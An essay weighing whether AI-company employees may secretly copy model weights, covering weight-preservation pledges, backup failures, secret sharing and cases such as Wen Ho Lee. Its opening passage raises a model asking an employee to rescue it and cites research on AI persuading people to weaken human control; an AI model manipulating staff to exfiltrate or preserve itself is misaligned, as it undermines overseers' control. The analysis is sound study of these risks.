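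The model itself might ask an employee to rescue it, but this would be weak evidence of what the model wants, or whether it wants anything, and could be manipulation. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts about five scenarios in which an AI persuades people to weaken human control, including one about an employee taking weights. The experts generally found the scenarios fairly realistic but disagreed about which were riskiest.

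Anthropic does not want its models to cooperate with a rescuer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how it wants its models to behave, states that if someone steals Claude's weights, the people then giving it instructions are no longer legitimate. It also tells Claude not to try to copy itself out of the company's control. These are the owner's rules, so they cannot settle whether a rescue would be right. But an engineer who saved Claude out of respect for its values would be saving a model that Anthropic had tried to train not to cooperate with its rescuer.

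### What official preservation leaves out

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on. Anthropic gave safety, users' attachment to models, research and the models' possible welfare as its reasons, and said it did not want to rule out any options irreversibly.

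Anthropic has kept to this position since. The Decoder reported that the constitution repeats the pledge for deployed models, and in *Model deprecations*, its customer page on model retirements, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again. It retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising to do the same for every model.

When Anthropic promised to preserve its model weights, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the measures went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. An employee at another lab may therefore have more reason to worry that old weights will be deleted, though a company can keep them without announcing it.

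For a released Claude model, the promise removes most of the reason to make a private copy. It does less for people who are attached to a model and want to talk to it, because an archive doesn't let them do that. A private copy would help them only if they also had a server that could run it.

The promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints or unreleased models that had no significant internal use, and Anthropic does not define "significant". These gaps matter most to researchers, because a checkpoint from halfway through training may show when a model acquired a dangerous skill, and an abandoned experiment may be the only example of some strange behaviour. The gaps matter less to people who might grow attached to a model, since few will have spent long with one of these, but those few are the people with access to its weights.

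A rough calculation shows how much difference an official archive makes. Take the same illustrative private copy as before, with about a 14% chance of leaking over five years and a 90% chance of being readable when somebody needs it. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the company loses its own copy in those five years. The chance that the private copy saves the model is then:

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

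Let L be the harm of losing the model and H the harm of a leak. The private copy does more good than harm only if:

0.009 × L > 0.14 × H

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing a model, and an unauthorised copy would prevent that loss but add about a 16% chance of a leak. For the copy to be justified, losing the model would have to be about 16 times as bad as leaking it. If the company has definitely decided to delete the model, the chance of loss rises to 100%, and the loss needs to be only about 16% as bad as a leak. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why a protective copy is much easier to defend when deletion is certain than when the company has a reliable archive.

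One problem with this defence is that a company that has decided to delete a model may have a good reason. *Model weight preservation* reports that three AI models each estimated the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. Guarding the copy properly would cost more, but a large company would rarely delete a model just to save money.

A company might delete a model because it is too dangerous to keep. Häggström raises this possibility in *On model weight preservation*, and *Model weight preservation* quotes it as his main objection to Anthropic's promise to preserve weights. He imagines that a deployed Claude model turns out to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", since an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He thinks Anthropic should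 break its promise in that case, and should probably not have made it. An engineer who secretly saved such a model would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

The decision to delete a model makes L certain, and it may also be a sign that H is very large. But a company might instead delete a model because it is embarrassing or could be evidence in a lawsuit. An employee who hears about the deletion may not know which explanation is true, and the executives who do know may have reasons not to tell them.

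### Four conditions and how weights fare under them

Philosophers who defend some unauthorised disclosures usually attach conditions. The secret should conceal a grave wrong, disclosure should be a last resort, and the person should take no more than they need and take care over the consequences. Critics can reply that the person who breaks the rule also decides whether the conditions hold, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. Still, the conditions are a more demanding test than whether that person means well.

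Lying to the public about a model's dangers would be a grave wrong, but deleting a model usually would not be, unless the deletion destroys evidence or the model has moral status. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". That uncertainty is a reason to keep an official archive, since little is lost if the model turns out to have no interests. It is a weaker reason to take a private copy, because a leak could hurt people whether or not the model has interests.

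Ellsberg comes closer than Hall to meeting the last-resort condition. He spent months trying to get Congress to act, while Hall went to the Soviets within a year of arriving at Los Alamos. A private copy is hardly a last resort for an AI employee who has not asked the company to archive the model, or at least to postpone its deletion. A request for a delay is often more likely to succeed, because a manager can agree to wait a month without accepting that the model deserves to be kept for ever.

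The hardest condition to meet with model weights is taking no more than necessary. A person with 7,000 pages can release 50 of them and keep back the names of agents or the details of weapons. Half the numbers in a model do not make a working model, so an employee who wants a usable copy has to take all of them. That copy has every capability of the original, including those unrelated to the employee's concern.

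Keeping the copy hidden also makes it harder to take care over the consequences. Whoever holds it has to protect it through house moves, illness and broken hardware for as long as it exists. If they die, relatives may sell the drive or give it away without knowing what is on it.

### When only the weights would prove the point

An employee who wants to expose wrongdoing will usually do better with documents than with the weights. A memo in which executives agree to hide a test result shows what they knew and when. The weights show neither. Taking them usually adds very little evidence and a great deal of danger, since the employee would have to find someone to run the model, who would then have it too.

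Taking a copy can be right in some cases. Suppose a company has told a regulator that its model cannot help design a biological weapon, and an employee has seen it help design one. Test records might prove this, but the company could say that the records were forged or the test was badly set up. Investigators could settle the matter by testing the model themselves, unless the company had already deleted or retrained it.

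Weights could matter even more if somebody had secretly trained a model to obey one person's orders in rare circumstances. One or two people could do this without writing anything down, and the behaviour might never appear in ordinary use, so the model might be the only evidence.

Even then, a private copy would have a weakness as evidence, because its holder could have altered the model with further training, and the company would quickly point this out. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, could show whether two copies are the same, but somebody trustworthy would have to record it before the dispute began. If an outside body held the hash and could order the company to preserve the file, investigators could test the model on the company's own servers, and no employee would need to take a copy.

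But a hash cannot restore a deleted model. The case for taking a copy is therefore most convincing when the weights are the only proof of serious wrongdoing, the company is about to destroy them, and nobody with the power to stop it will act. Those circumstances might justify getting the weights to an investigator who can keep them secure, but not keeping another copy afterwards, because the evidence would already be safe.

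## The view that private copies are a symptom of poor recovery

If an engineer copies the weights because they do not trust the official backups, the copy is still a breach, but on this view the company also has a problem with its backups. If it only punishes the engineer, other engineers will still have the same reason to make copies.

The idea comes from research on usable security, which looks at why people break security rules and how to make the rules easier to follow.

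### Why careful employees break security rules

For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, roughly half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true figure may be higher. One employee blamed a rule requiring a new password every month. Such rules are meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but in practice they lead staff to write passwords on sticky notes.

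Security departments tended to see this as carelessness and respond with stricter rules, which took even more effort to follow. Adams and Sasse instead blamed badly designed systems and poor communication. Nobody had told staff much about the threats, so they decided for themselves what needed protecting. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

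*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. All 118 knew they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway. The paper uses the term shadow security for the measures that security-conscious staff devise when they think they cannot follow the official ones.

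Twelve of the interviewees kept local copies of their working files because of problems with the company's remote connection. One described moving large files to a laptop when the network was slow and back at the end of the day. Another 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. In one team, a new member waited about four months for access to the systems and used colleagues' logins in the meantime.

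The 12 people with local files most closely resemble an engineer with a private copy of weights. They meant no harm, and their employer could have removed their reason for making copies by fixing the connection. But they copied files to keep working, not to guard against loss. They were also 12 of 118 volunteers at a single company, so their share is weak evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere.

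Kirlappos and colleagues warn that shadow security often manages an organisation's risks badly and gives staff a false sense of security. One interviewee carried files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, although deleted files can often be recovered. An AI engineer might similarly believe that a drive in a drawer is safe because it is not connected to the internet.

Eight interviewees also said that the company seemed to ignore the security problems they reported. An AI company should worry about this even if it has no private copies yet. Someone who asks for a checkpoint to be kept and never gets an answer may conclude that making a private copy is the only way to preserve it.

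### Three failures of official backups

Probably in 1998, someone at the animation studio Pixar ran a command that began deleting *Toy Story 2* during its production. Staff noticed the characters' files vanishing and had a colleague unplug the server, but about 90% of the film was already gone. According to The Next Web's *How Pixar's Toy Story 2 was deleted twice* (2012), the tape backups were faulty. They had reached a size limit of 4 gigabytes, and the log that should have recorded the error was on the same full volume, so nobody saw a warning.

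Pixar restored the film from the tapes, rendered about 2,000 test frames that looked fine, and called the crew back to work. Only several days later did it discover that the restored version was incomplete. At a crisis meeting, the film's supervising technical director, Galyn Susman, remembered that she had a copy at home. She and a colleague, Oren Jacob, wrapped the computer in blankets, secured it with seat belts and drove it back to the studio.

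The home copy was only a partial fix. Jacob, in *How Toy Story 2 Was Deleted*, recalls that it was about two weeks old, while the last full backup the team thought might work was two months old. Neither was reliable enough to use alone. Staff compared both with stray files from around the building, accepted about 70,000 files and checked another 30,000 by eye over a weekend. They never recovered several per cent of the files. Some months later Pixar rewrote the film and remade nearly all of it, so most of the work the home copy saved was not in the released version.

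The evidence suggests that Susman did not break the rules when she saved the film, though people sometimes tell the story as if she did. She had recently had a baby and was working from home. The Next Web reports that "they" connected the computer to Pixar's network, copied the whole film onto it and then sent updates over the internet, which suggests that colleagues knew about it. *Deleting Toy Story 2* (Walker, 2015) quotes the account of Pixar's president, Ed Catmull, that Susman set up a system that automatically copied the film to her home once a week. *How a Mom on Maternity Leave Saved ‘Toy Story 2’* (McGuinness) describes the machine as a company computer but gives no source. Upworthy's *How a work from home mom saved ‘Toy Story 2’* quotes Susman as saying simply that she had the copy because she needed a computer at home.

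None of these accounts mentions formal permission or a rule against such copies. Techdirt's *How Toy Story 2 Almost Got Deleted* (2012) includes speculation that the copy was outside company policy, but no evidence. The copy was most likely part of an accepted working arrangement, which makes it a poor precedent for taking files in secret.

But like a private copy, it wasn't on any list of backups. Pixar spent days restoring from bad tapes and working on the result before Susman thought of the computer at home. If the studio had kept a record of every copy, it could have fetched that one on the first day.

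GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had a similar failure on 31 January 2017. An engineer trying to repair a secondary database deleted files from the main one by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the daily backups turned out not to exist, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The program had emailed error messages, but the mail server had rejected them.

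About six hours before the accident, an engineer had happened to copy the database into a test environment to try out some changes on recent data. Without that copy, the newest one would have been almost 24 hours old. GitLab still lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment had slow disks.

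The engineer's copy was a lucky accident, but it was on company systems with restricted access, so GitLab benefited from it without anyone taking customers' data home. The company found that no one had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. It then planned to appoint an owner, automate the tests and take hourly snapshots.

South Korea provides the best argument for a private copy. Jeong (2025) reports that from 2018 the government required officials to store their work documents on G-Drive, a central service, instead of on their own computers. On 26 September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the service had no backup. Jeong says about 750,000 civil servants were affected, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*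 reports 191,000 across 74 agencies.

김 (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, reports that state auditors found the centre had left G-Drive out of its backups on the grounds that it held a large volume of unstructured data. Of the 709 government systems at the site, 237 had their original and backup storage in the same server room. Only 54 had a disaster recovery system, and only seven of those proved useful in the recovery. The auditors estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including lost documents and working time.

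After the fire, officials had to rewrite some draft rules from scratch. They also shared a manual for finding G-Drive documents in temporary folders on their own computers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems*. The policy was not to keep files there, but these leftover files were some of the only copies they had.

One backup in another city would have protected the files better than secret copies in officials' homes, although an official who had kept such copies would have looked very sensible that week. If every official had kept them, there would have been government documents in hundreds of thousands of homes. An employer that bans local copies becomes the only keeper of the data, so an AI company that bans private copies of weights has a duty to its staff to keep a working backup.

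Nobody in the three cases made a copy because they distrusted the official backup. Susman wanted to work from home, and GitLab's engineer wanted to run a test. Staff at both companies discovered that the backups had failed only when they needed them. The cases therefore show that official backups can fail badly, but they don't show that bad backups cause private copying. Employees may trust a broken backup, or distrust a good one because nobody has shown them that it works. An AI company that wants to remove distrust as a motive for copying has to fix its recovery arrangements and let staff see the results.

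### What an AI company has to be able to recover

A company can lose a model's weights in several ways, and a backup that protects against one can be useless against another. To recover from an accidental deletion, the company needs a copy that does not change when the original does. Many organisations run a replica, which copies every change to the original, so that they can switch to it if a server breaks. But a replica can copy the deletion too.

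Corruption is harder to notice because a model could still run after a faulty disk altered some of the numbers in its checkpoint, just as Pixar's incomplete film still rendered. The company can record a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file, then check the file against the hash before restoring it. This detects later changes but not errors already in the file, so the company also needs to keep some older checkpoints.

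Criminals use ransomware to encrypt an organisation's files and then demand payment for the key. They often try to destroy the backups first, and an insider who wants to sabotage the company could do the same. The usual defence is a deletion lock, a storage setting that prevents anyone, even an administrator, from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. The lock doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the file. It also doesn't protect the file from fire, so the company needs copies at separate sites, preferably with different administrators.

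Engineers usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent work an organisation can tolerate losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long restoring a system may take. In 2017 GitLab lost about six hours of work and took more than 18 hours to restore its service. South Korea now wants its most important systems back within an hour of a disaster, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. The government plans disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028, according to 한 (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*.

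For an AI company, the first target matters most during training. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and lasts 100 days. If the company backs up the model once a day, an accident can destroy up to $1 million of work. Hourly backups reduce that maximum to about $42,000. A finished model no longer changes, so one verified set of backups is enough for as long as the storage lasts.

The second target depends on the connection. The trillion-parameter model from earlier takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. GitLab's disks delivered around 60 million bits per second, and at that speed a full restore would take:

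1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) ≈ 267,000 seconds ≈ 74 hours

Restoring the model within an hour would require a connection about 74 times as fast. The company might want that speed for a model that customers are using, although such a model usually runs on many servers and is unlikely to be lost from all of them at once. For an old checkpoint, three days is probably fine. A slow connection also gives the company more time to notice someone stealing the weights.

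No company can keep everything. If each full checkpoint takes 10 terabytes, 100 daily checkpoints add up to 1,000 terabytes, more than the 858 terabytes that South Korea lost. The Daejeon centre used size as its excuse for having no backup, so an AI company should decide in advance what it will keep. Sensible choices include every released model, the latest few checkpoints of a run in progress, and one checkpoint from before and one from after each main stage of training. The company should also keep any model that has shown dangerous or unexplained behaviour, and any that investigators or a court may want to examine.

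A list like this will miss some checkpoints that turn out to matter, and the researchers who work with them are the most likely to notice. The company could let any researcher place a 30-day hold on a checkpoint with a short form, and have a small group decide within that time whether to keep it for longer. The form should need no approval, because a hold is easy to reverse and costs little more than storage. It would let a worried researcher delay a deletion without letting them take the weights anywhere. The company would need to limit the number of holds per person, because some people would otherwise place one on every checkpoint.

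A hold is enough for someone who fears the company will carelessly delete a checkpoint. It helps less if the person suspects executives want to destroy evidence, because the same executives may control the group that decides.

### Backups that no one person can open

Two or three encrypted copies at separate sites would protect against all of these losses. Encryption makes the files useless to anyone without the key, so the company can store terabytes of data in several places and concentrate on guarding the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, which makes it easy to protect but also easy to lose. Losing it would be equivalent to losing every backup.

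A company that gives its key to one employee depends on that person's memory, health and honesty. Giving the whole key to five employees makes it very hard to lose, but any of the five can misuse it. Secret sharing avoids this choice by splitting the key into parts, so that a set number of holders must combine theirs to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

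Shamir's method hides the key in a curve. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The company picks a random curve of the type called a parabola that has the height 7 at x = 0, such as:

y = 7 + 2x + x²

Each holder gets one point on the curve. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one parabola passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the curve and read off its height at x = 0. For the first three holders, the calculation comes to:

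3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Two holders cannot do this, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that two parts together reveal nothing about the key.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that over five years each holder has a 10% chance of losing a part and a 2% chance of misusing it, and that the holders' failures are independent. The company can no longer recover the key if at least three of the five lose their parts:

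10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%

The key is exposed if at least three misuse theirs:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008%

A single private keeper with the same habits has a 10% chance of losing the key and a 2% chance of misusing it. Sharing the key makes loss about 12 times less likely and misuse more than 250 times less likely. The 10% and 2% figures are invented, but for any reasonably careful group of holders, a shared key is less likely to be lost and less likely to be misused.

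The result also depends on how many parts it takes to recover the key:

| Who can use the key | Chance of losing it | Chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of five keepers | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| Any four of five | 8% | 0.00008% |
| All five together | 41% | Almost zero |

The second row shows what happens if five engineers each keep a private copy. The model is almost certain to survive, but there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of the five will misuse it. Requiring all five holders to supply their parts has the opposite problem, because losing a single part makes the backups unreadable.

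Failures that affect several holders at once make these figures much worse. If all five keep their parts in the same office safe, one fire can destroy them all. A 1% chance of such an event in the five years raises the chance of losing the key from 0.86% to about 1.8%. A 0.1% chance of one attack that exposes every part, perhaps through a flaw in a device that all the holders use, raises the chance of exposure from 0.008% to about 0.11%, which is 14 times as high. If the holders always fail together, the shared key is no safer than a key held by one person.

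So the company should choose holders who work in different places, use different devices and report to different managers. If all five report to the chief executive, one order might be enough to bring three parts together. Giving one or two parts to trustees outside the company would make this harder, and might reassure employees who distrust its executives.

Regular restore drills reduce the risk of loss much further. In a drill, the holders recover the key, restore a checkpoint and check that the model works. If someone has lost a part, the holders find out and can issue a new set. With a drill every year, the company loses the key only if three holders lose their parts in the same year. On the same assumptions, the chance of losing the key within five years is about 0.04%, compared with 0.86% without drills. The company should record who took part in each drill, what they restored and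 how long it took, because GitLab had several backup procedures and still found no recent daily backup when it needed one.

A drill also creates a brief risk, because the whole key exists in one place while the holders combine their parts, and whoever controls the machine could copy it. Companies can reduce this risk with a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses the key without revealing it. They can also require two people to approve access to the restored files.

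The same arrangement helps when the company decides that a model is too dangerous to keep. A deletion lock would prevent administrators from removing the backups for some time, but three holders can make them unreadable immediately by destroying their parts of the key, because the other two cannot recover it. Opening the backup and destroying it therefore each require three of the five holders, which is the majority rule that did best in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse.

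Secret sharing removes a reason for making a private copy, but it protects only the backups. A model has to be readable while it is running or training, and an engineer with access to it then can copy it without using the shared key.

### Whether every backup is another target

Security staff may object that a company worried about copies should not make more of them. Each backup site brings its own buildings, software and administrators.

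The objection is much stronger for readable copies than for encrypted ones. Suppose that each of three backup sites has the same 3% yearly risk of theft as the private copies discussed earlier, which is pessimistic for a professional data centre. Over five years, the chance that someone steals the files from at least one site is:

1 − 0.97^15 ≈ 0.37

But the thief also needs the key. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a thief getting usable weights is 37% of 0.008%, or about 0.003%. A single unencrypted copy in an engineer's flat has a 14% chance of ending up with someone else over the same period.

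The true gap is probably smaller, because an intelligence service that steals the files will go after the key holders next. It can also wait, because the stolen files will still open with the old key even if the company re-encrypts its own backups with a new one. If an employee sells part of the old key ten years later, the company may have forgotten that it mattered.

Extra backup sites soon add little protection, as extra private copies did. With the same 10% chance that a copy is unreadable, and a 0.86% chance of losing the key, recovery from a single site fails about 11% of the time. A second site reduces this to 1.8% and a third to about 1%. A fourth reduces it only to 0.9%, because most of the remaining risk is of losing the key, which another copy of the files does not reduce. The objection is therefore a good reason to stop at two or three sites, but it does not justify having no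 backup.

There seems to be little public information about how leading AI companies back up their weights. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models sets a minimum period for keeping them, but it does not specify how many copies exist, who can open them or whether anyone has tested restoring them. Some of this secrecy makes sense, since a list of backup sites would help thieves.

The date and result of the last restore drill would be much less useful to them, and a company could at least share those with its own staff. After its accident, GitLab worked on a public page showing the state of its backups. Within two weeks of the deletion, GitLab pointed out that one type of backup on the page was three days old and explained why.

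## Whether a protective motive can be believed

An engineer caught with a private copy of a model's weights can say it was a backup. Official backups fail often enough that this could be true, but a thief would say the same. US investigators faced this problem in 1999, when they learned that the nuclear weapons scientist Wen Ho Lee had copied many secret files onto portable tapes. Lee said the tapes were backups, but prosecutors charged him with intending to harm the United States.

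### The tapes that Wen Ho Lee called backups

Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, joined the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in 1978. He worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, on computer codes used in their development. In his memoir, according to Fox News, he says that he lost several files, including an important code about nuclear reactor safety, when the laboratory converted its computer system in 1993. He says he made his own copies because he no longer trusted the system.

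Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave the Senate a very different account. Their *Statement for the Record* (2000) described an "elaborate scheme" to move the equivalent of 400,000 pages of weapons files, which took Lee nearly 40 hours over 70 days. The laboratory had a secure network and an open one, and Lee had to deliberately override the safeguards that stopped classified files from crossing by accident. In 1993 and 1994 he copied files from the open network onto tapes, using a colleague's computer in another division. Nine of those tapes held classified files, and he made a tenth in 1997.

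The 400,000 pages came to about 806 megabytes, so the two-terabyte model described earlier is roughly 2,500 times as large. But size is a poor measure of the danger, because the files included the codes for simulating a nuclear explosion, the data needed to run them, and what officials called electronic blueprints of actual weapons.

Lee eventually admitted making the tapes, but his reasons remained in dispute. Reno and Freeh pointed out that he had collected many files he didn't directly need for his work and had removed the classification markings from three documents. Neither step was necessary to guard against losing files again, which was his explanation. That explanation also doesn't account for why he left the classified files on the open network for about five years, where anyone with his password could have reached them over the internet.

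Other evidence fits both explanations. Agents found a notebook at Lee's home with an index of the tapes and instructions for making them. A careful person would index their backups, and a thief would also want to know what was on each tape. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), the president of another weapons laboratory testified that Lee had arranged the files so that the codes would run with little further instruction. Prosecutors found this alarming, but a backup that doesn't run is useless, as Pixar discovered with *Toy Story 2*. A protector and a thief would both want a complete, working copy of a model's weights, so the quality of a copy is very weak evidence of why it was made.

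### Five years of missed chances

The laboratory's system for detecting unusual computer use flagged Lee's copying in 1993. It also flagged an average of 180 other users a week. An Energy Department official knew about Lee's activity but did not act on it or tell the FBI.

In April 1994 the FBI opened an inquiry into Lee because he appeared to know a senior Chinese weapons scientist whom he had never reported meeting. Lee was still moving files at the time. The Justice Department's *Final Report* (2000), an internal review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, concludes that agents might have caught him in the act if they had searched his computer promptly instead of five years later.

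Part of the delay was over whether the FBI needed a court order. Lee had signed a form in 1995 agreeing to monitoring of his computer use, but the FBI did not learn of it until 1999. The Justice Department's review says this fact was "literally just one question away". The FBI instead sought secret surveillance under a foreign intelligence law, and in August 1997 Justice Department lawyers declined to take the request to court.

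Freeh then told the Energy Department that the investigation no longer required Lee to stay in his job. Lee kept his access for over a year. Laboratory staff had installed a tape drive on his classified computer while he was the main suspect in an espionage case, and he used it to make the tenth tape.

The last good chance to collect the tapes came on 23 December 1998, when Lee took a lie detector test. The contractors who ran it told the FBI he had passed, although later reviewers found the result inconclusive or worse. The laboratory suspended his access to X Division the same day. Lee later told investigators that the tapes were in his office at the time, so someone could have collected them.

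Lee tried to get back into X Division on the evening of 23 December 1998, again at about half past three the next morning, and 12 more times before 10 February. The computer help desk restored his account because nobody had told its staff about the suspension. He then deleted more than 360 files. By the time agents searched his office in March 1999, the tapes they most wanted were gone.

Lee said he deleted the files and threw the tapes into a laboratory bin because he was no longer entitled to have the classified data. Agents spent days searching the county landfill for the tapes. His explanation is possible, but a person who wants to return material to its owner can hand it to a security officer. By throwing the tapes away, Lee also destroyed the best evidence that nobody else had used them.

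### The judge's apology

Police arrested Lee on 10 December 1999 on 59 counts. He spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, because prosecutors argued that even a harmless-sounding message from him might help a foreign power find the missing tapes. One laboratory official testified that the files could, in the wrong hands, "change the global strategic balance".

The case weakened over the following summer. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, disputed the government's description of the files. Another weapons scientist, John Richter, testified that 99% of the information was unclassified, though he later told the Senate that this applied only to the codes. The lead FBI agent had told the court that Lee misled his colleague by saying he wanted to copy a CV, but the agent had to correct this because Lee had said he wanted to copy some files.

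On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Lee (2000) admits that he used an unsecure computer to make one tape in 1994 and kept it, knowing that he was not allowed to have it outside X Division. He does not say in the statement why he made the tape.

Judge James Parker told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged" by his detention and apologised for ordering it, saying that the executive branch had led him astray. The apology was for jailing Lee and was not a finding that he was innocent, though people sometimes treat it as one. Parker had written earlier that Lee lied to colleagues and investigators about the tapes. Shortly before the plea, Lee also revealed that he had copied some of the tapes, so 14 or more might have been missing rather than seven.

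The Senate Judiciary Committee called the investigation inept and the conditions of Lee's detention unjustified, but it also concluded that the files were important and that only luck could have kept them out of the wrong hands. It thought the entire truth "will likely never be known", because neither the government nor Lee had enough credibility left to tell the story.

The FBI found no direct evidence that Lee gave secrets to a foreign government. But nobody outside his circle can confirm what happened to the tapes, and the computer records do not rule out a leak. During a trip to Taiwan in 1998, Lee opened the directory that held the classified files and transferred two unclassified ones. According to the Justice Department's review, the logs could not show whether anyone had taken classified files in the same way.

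This leaves his motive unproven either way. He may have started with a real fear of losing his work and then copied far more than he needed. Employers should expect more cases like this, in which the backup story is partly true.

### How the search for a Chinese spy damaged the inquiry

The FBI investigated Lee over a suspected leak to China and was not looking for tapes. In 1995 the US government learned that China had obtained secret information about the W-88, a modern American warhead. An Energy Department inquiry named Lee and his wife as the most logical suspects, and the FBI then investigated hardly anyone else. In *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the same internal review, Bellows concludes that Lee should have been a suspect but not the only one.

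People disagree about how far Lee's ethnicity was responsible for the suspicion of him. Bellows quotes an investigator's plan from June 1995 to start with US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design, on the grounds that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. Bellows says nobody carried out this plan, and that Lee's name came up because of his contact with an earlier espionage suspect and because the FBI was already looking into him. Bellows found no evidence of racial bias, and the Senate Judiciary Committee also rejected the accusation.

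But Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former counterintelligence chief, said Lee's ethnicity was "a major factor", according to Time's *Accusations of Racism Roil Chinese Spy Case*. The Energy Department was about to punish Vrooman over the case, which gave him a reason to blame others, and he told the Senate he had no documents to support his claim. Gehrke (2001), in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*, reports that Bellows's conclusion also contradicted two other government investigators. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, praised most of the review but called this part weak because Bellows did not appear to have interviewed the people who made the accusation.

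Suspicion based on ethnicity could do harm in Lee's case even if no investigator disliked Chinese Americans. An FBI affidavit stated that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targets ethnic Chinese people overseas. If so, this applied equally to every colleague of Chinese descent, almost all of whom were presumably loyal, so it could not help anyone decide whether his tapes were a backup. But it made espionage seem a natural explanation of his behaviour, and the FBI looked for evidence to fit that explanation.

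In August 1998 an agent posing as a Chinese official phoned Lee and asked to meet him. Lee agreed, but called back about ten minutes later to decline, mentioning the laboratory's rule about reporting such meetings. Agents also spent months investigating whether he was sending secret messages from his house by satellite, but the FBI later concluded that the signals it had noticed had no proven link to him. During this time, the files were in a directory under his own name on the laboratory's open network.

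The suspicion also damaged the government's credibility. Lee's lawyers argued that prosecutors had singled him out, and the plea deal came shortly before the government was due to give the judge a large volume of documents on that claim. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press. An AI company that treated foreign-born researchers as likely spies would risk the same mistakes, and would discourage those researchers from admitting they had made a copy while there was still time to recover it.

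### Terry Childs and the passwords of San Francisco

Lee copied files that his employer still had, whereas Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, kept the city from controlling its own main computer network. Childs had built much of the network, which carried officials' emails, payroll files and police records, and only he had the passwords needed to manage it.

In July 2008 managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He refused, then gave them some that did not work. Police arrested him a few days later. When the mayor, Gavin Newsom, visited him in jail, Childs finally gave him the real passwords.

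Childs said he was protecting the network from people who were not qualified to run it. He also objected that others were listening on a speakerphone when managers asked for the passwords, which is a reasonable security concern. The network kept running throughout the dispute, and he handed over the passwords once he found someone he trusted. But the city could not manage its own network for nearly two weeks, and it had no guarantee that he would change his mind. In 2010 a jury convicted him of denying the city access to its computer system, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

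He may well have been sincere, but he had decided that only he could judge who was fit to control the system, and he decided this while he was losing his position. An engineer who keeps a model's weights because the company's executives can't be trusted with them makes a similar claim. An outsider would find it very hard to tell concern for the model from reluctance to give up power over it, and the engineer may too.

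### How people excuse breaking a rule

In criminology, a neutralisation is a justification that lets a person break a rule without feeling guilty. Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the idea in 1957 in their work on juvenile delinquents, who often accepted that stealing was wrong but had a reason why their own case was different.

Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the idea to computer security at work. They gave employees short stories about someone breaking a security rule and asked how likely the employees would be to do the same. They also measured six kinds of justification, including the claims that the act hurt nobody, that it was necessary, and that loyalty to something more important required it. Employees who accepted such justifications were more likely to say they would break the rule. After controlling for these justifications, the researchers found that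 the threat of formal punishment did not significantly predict what employees said they would do.

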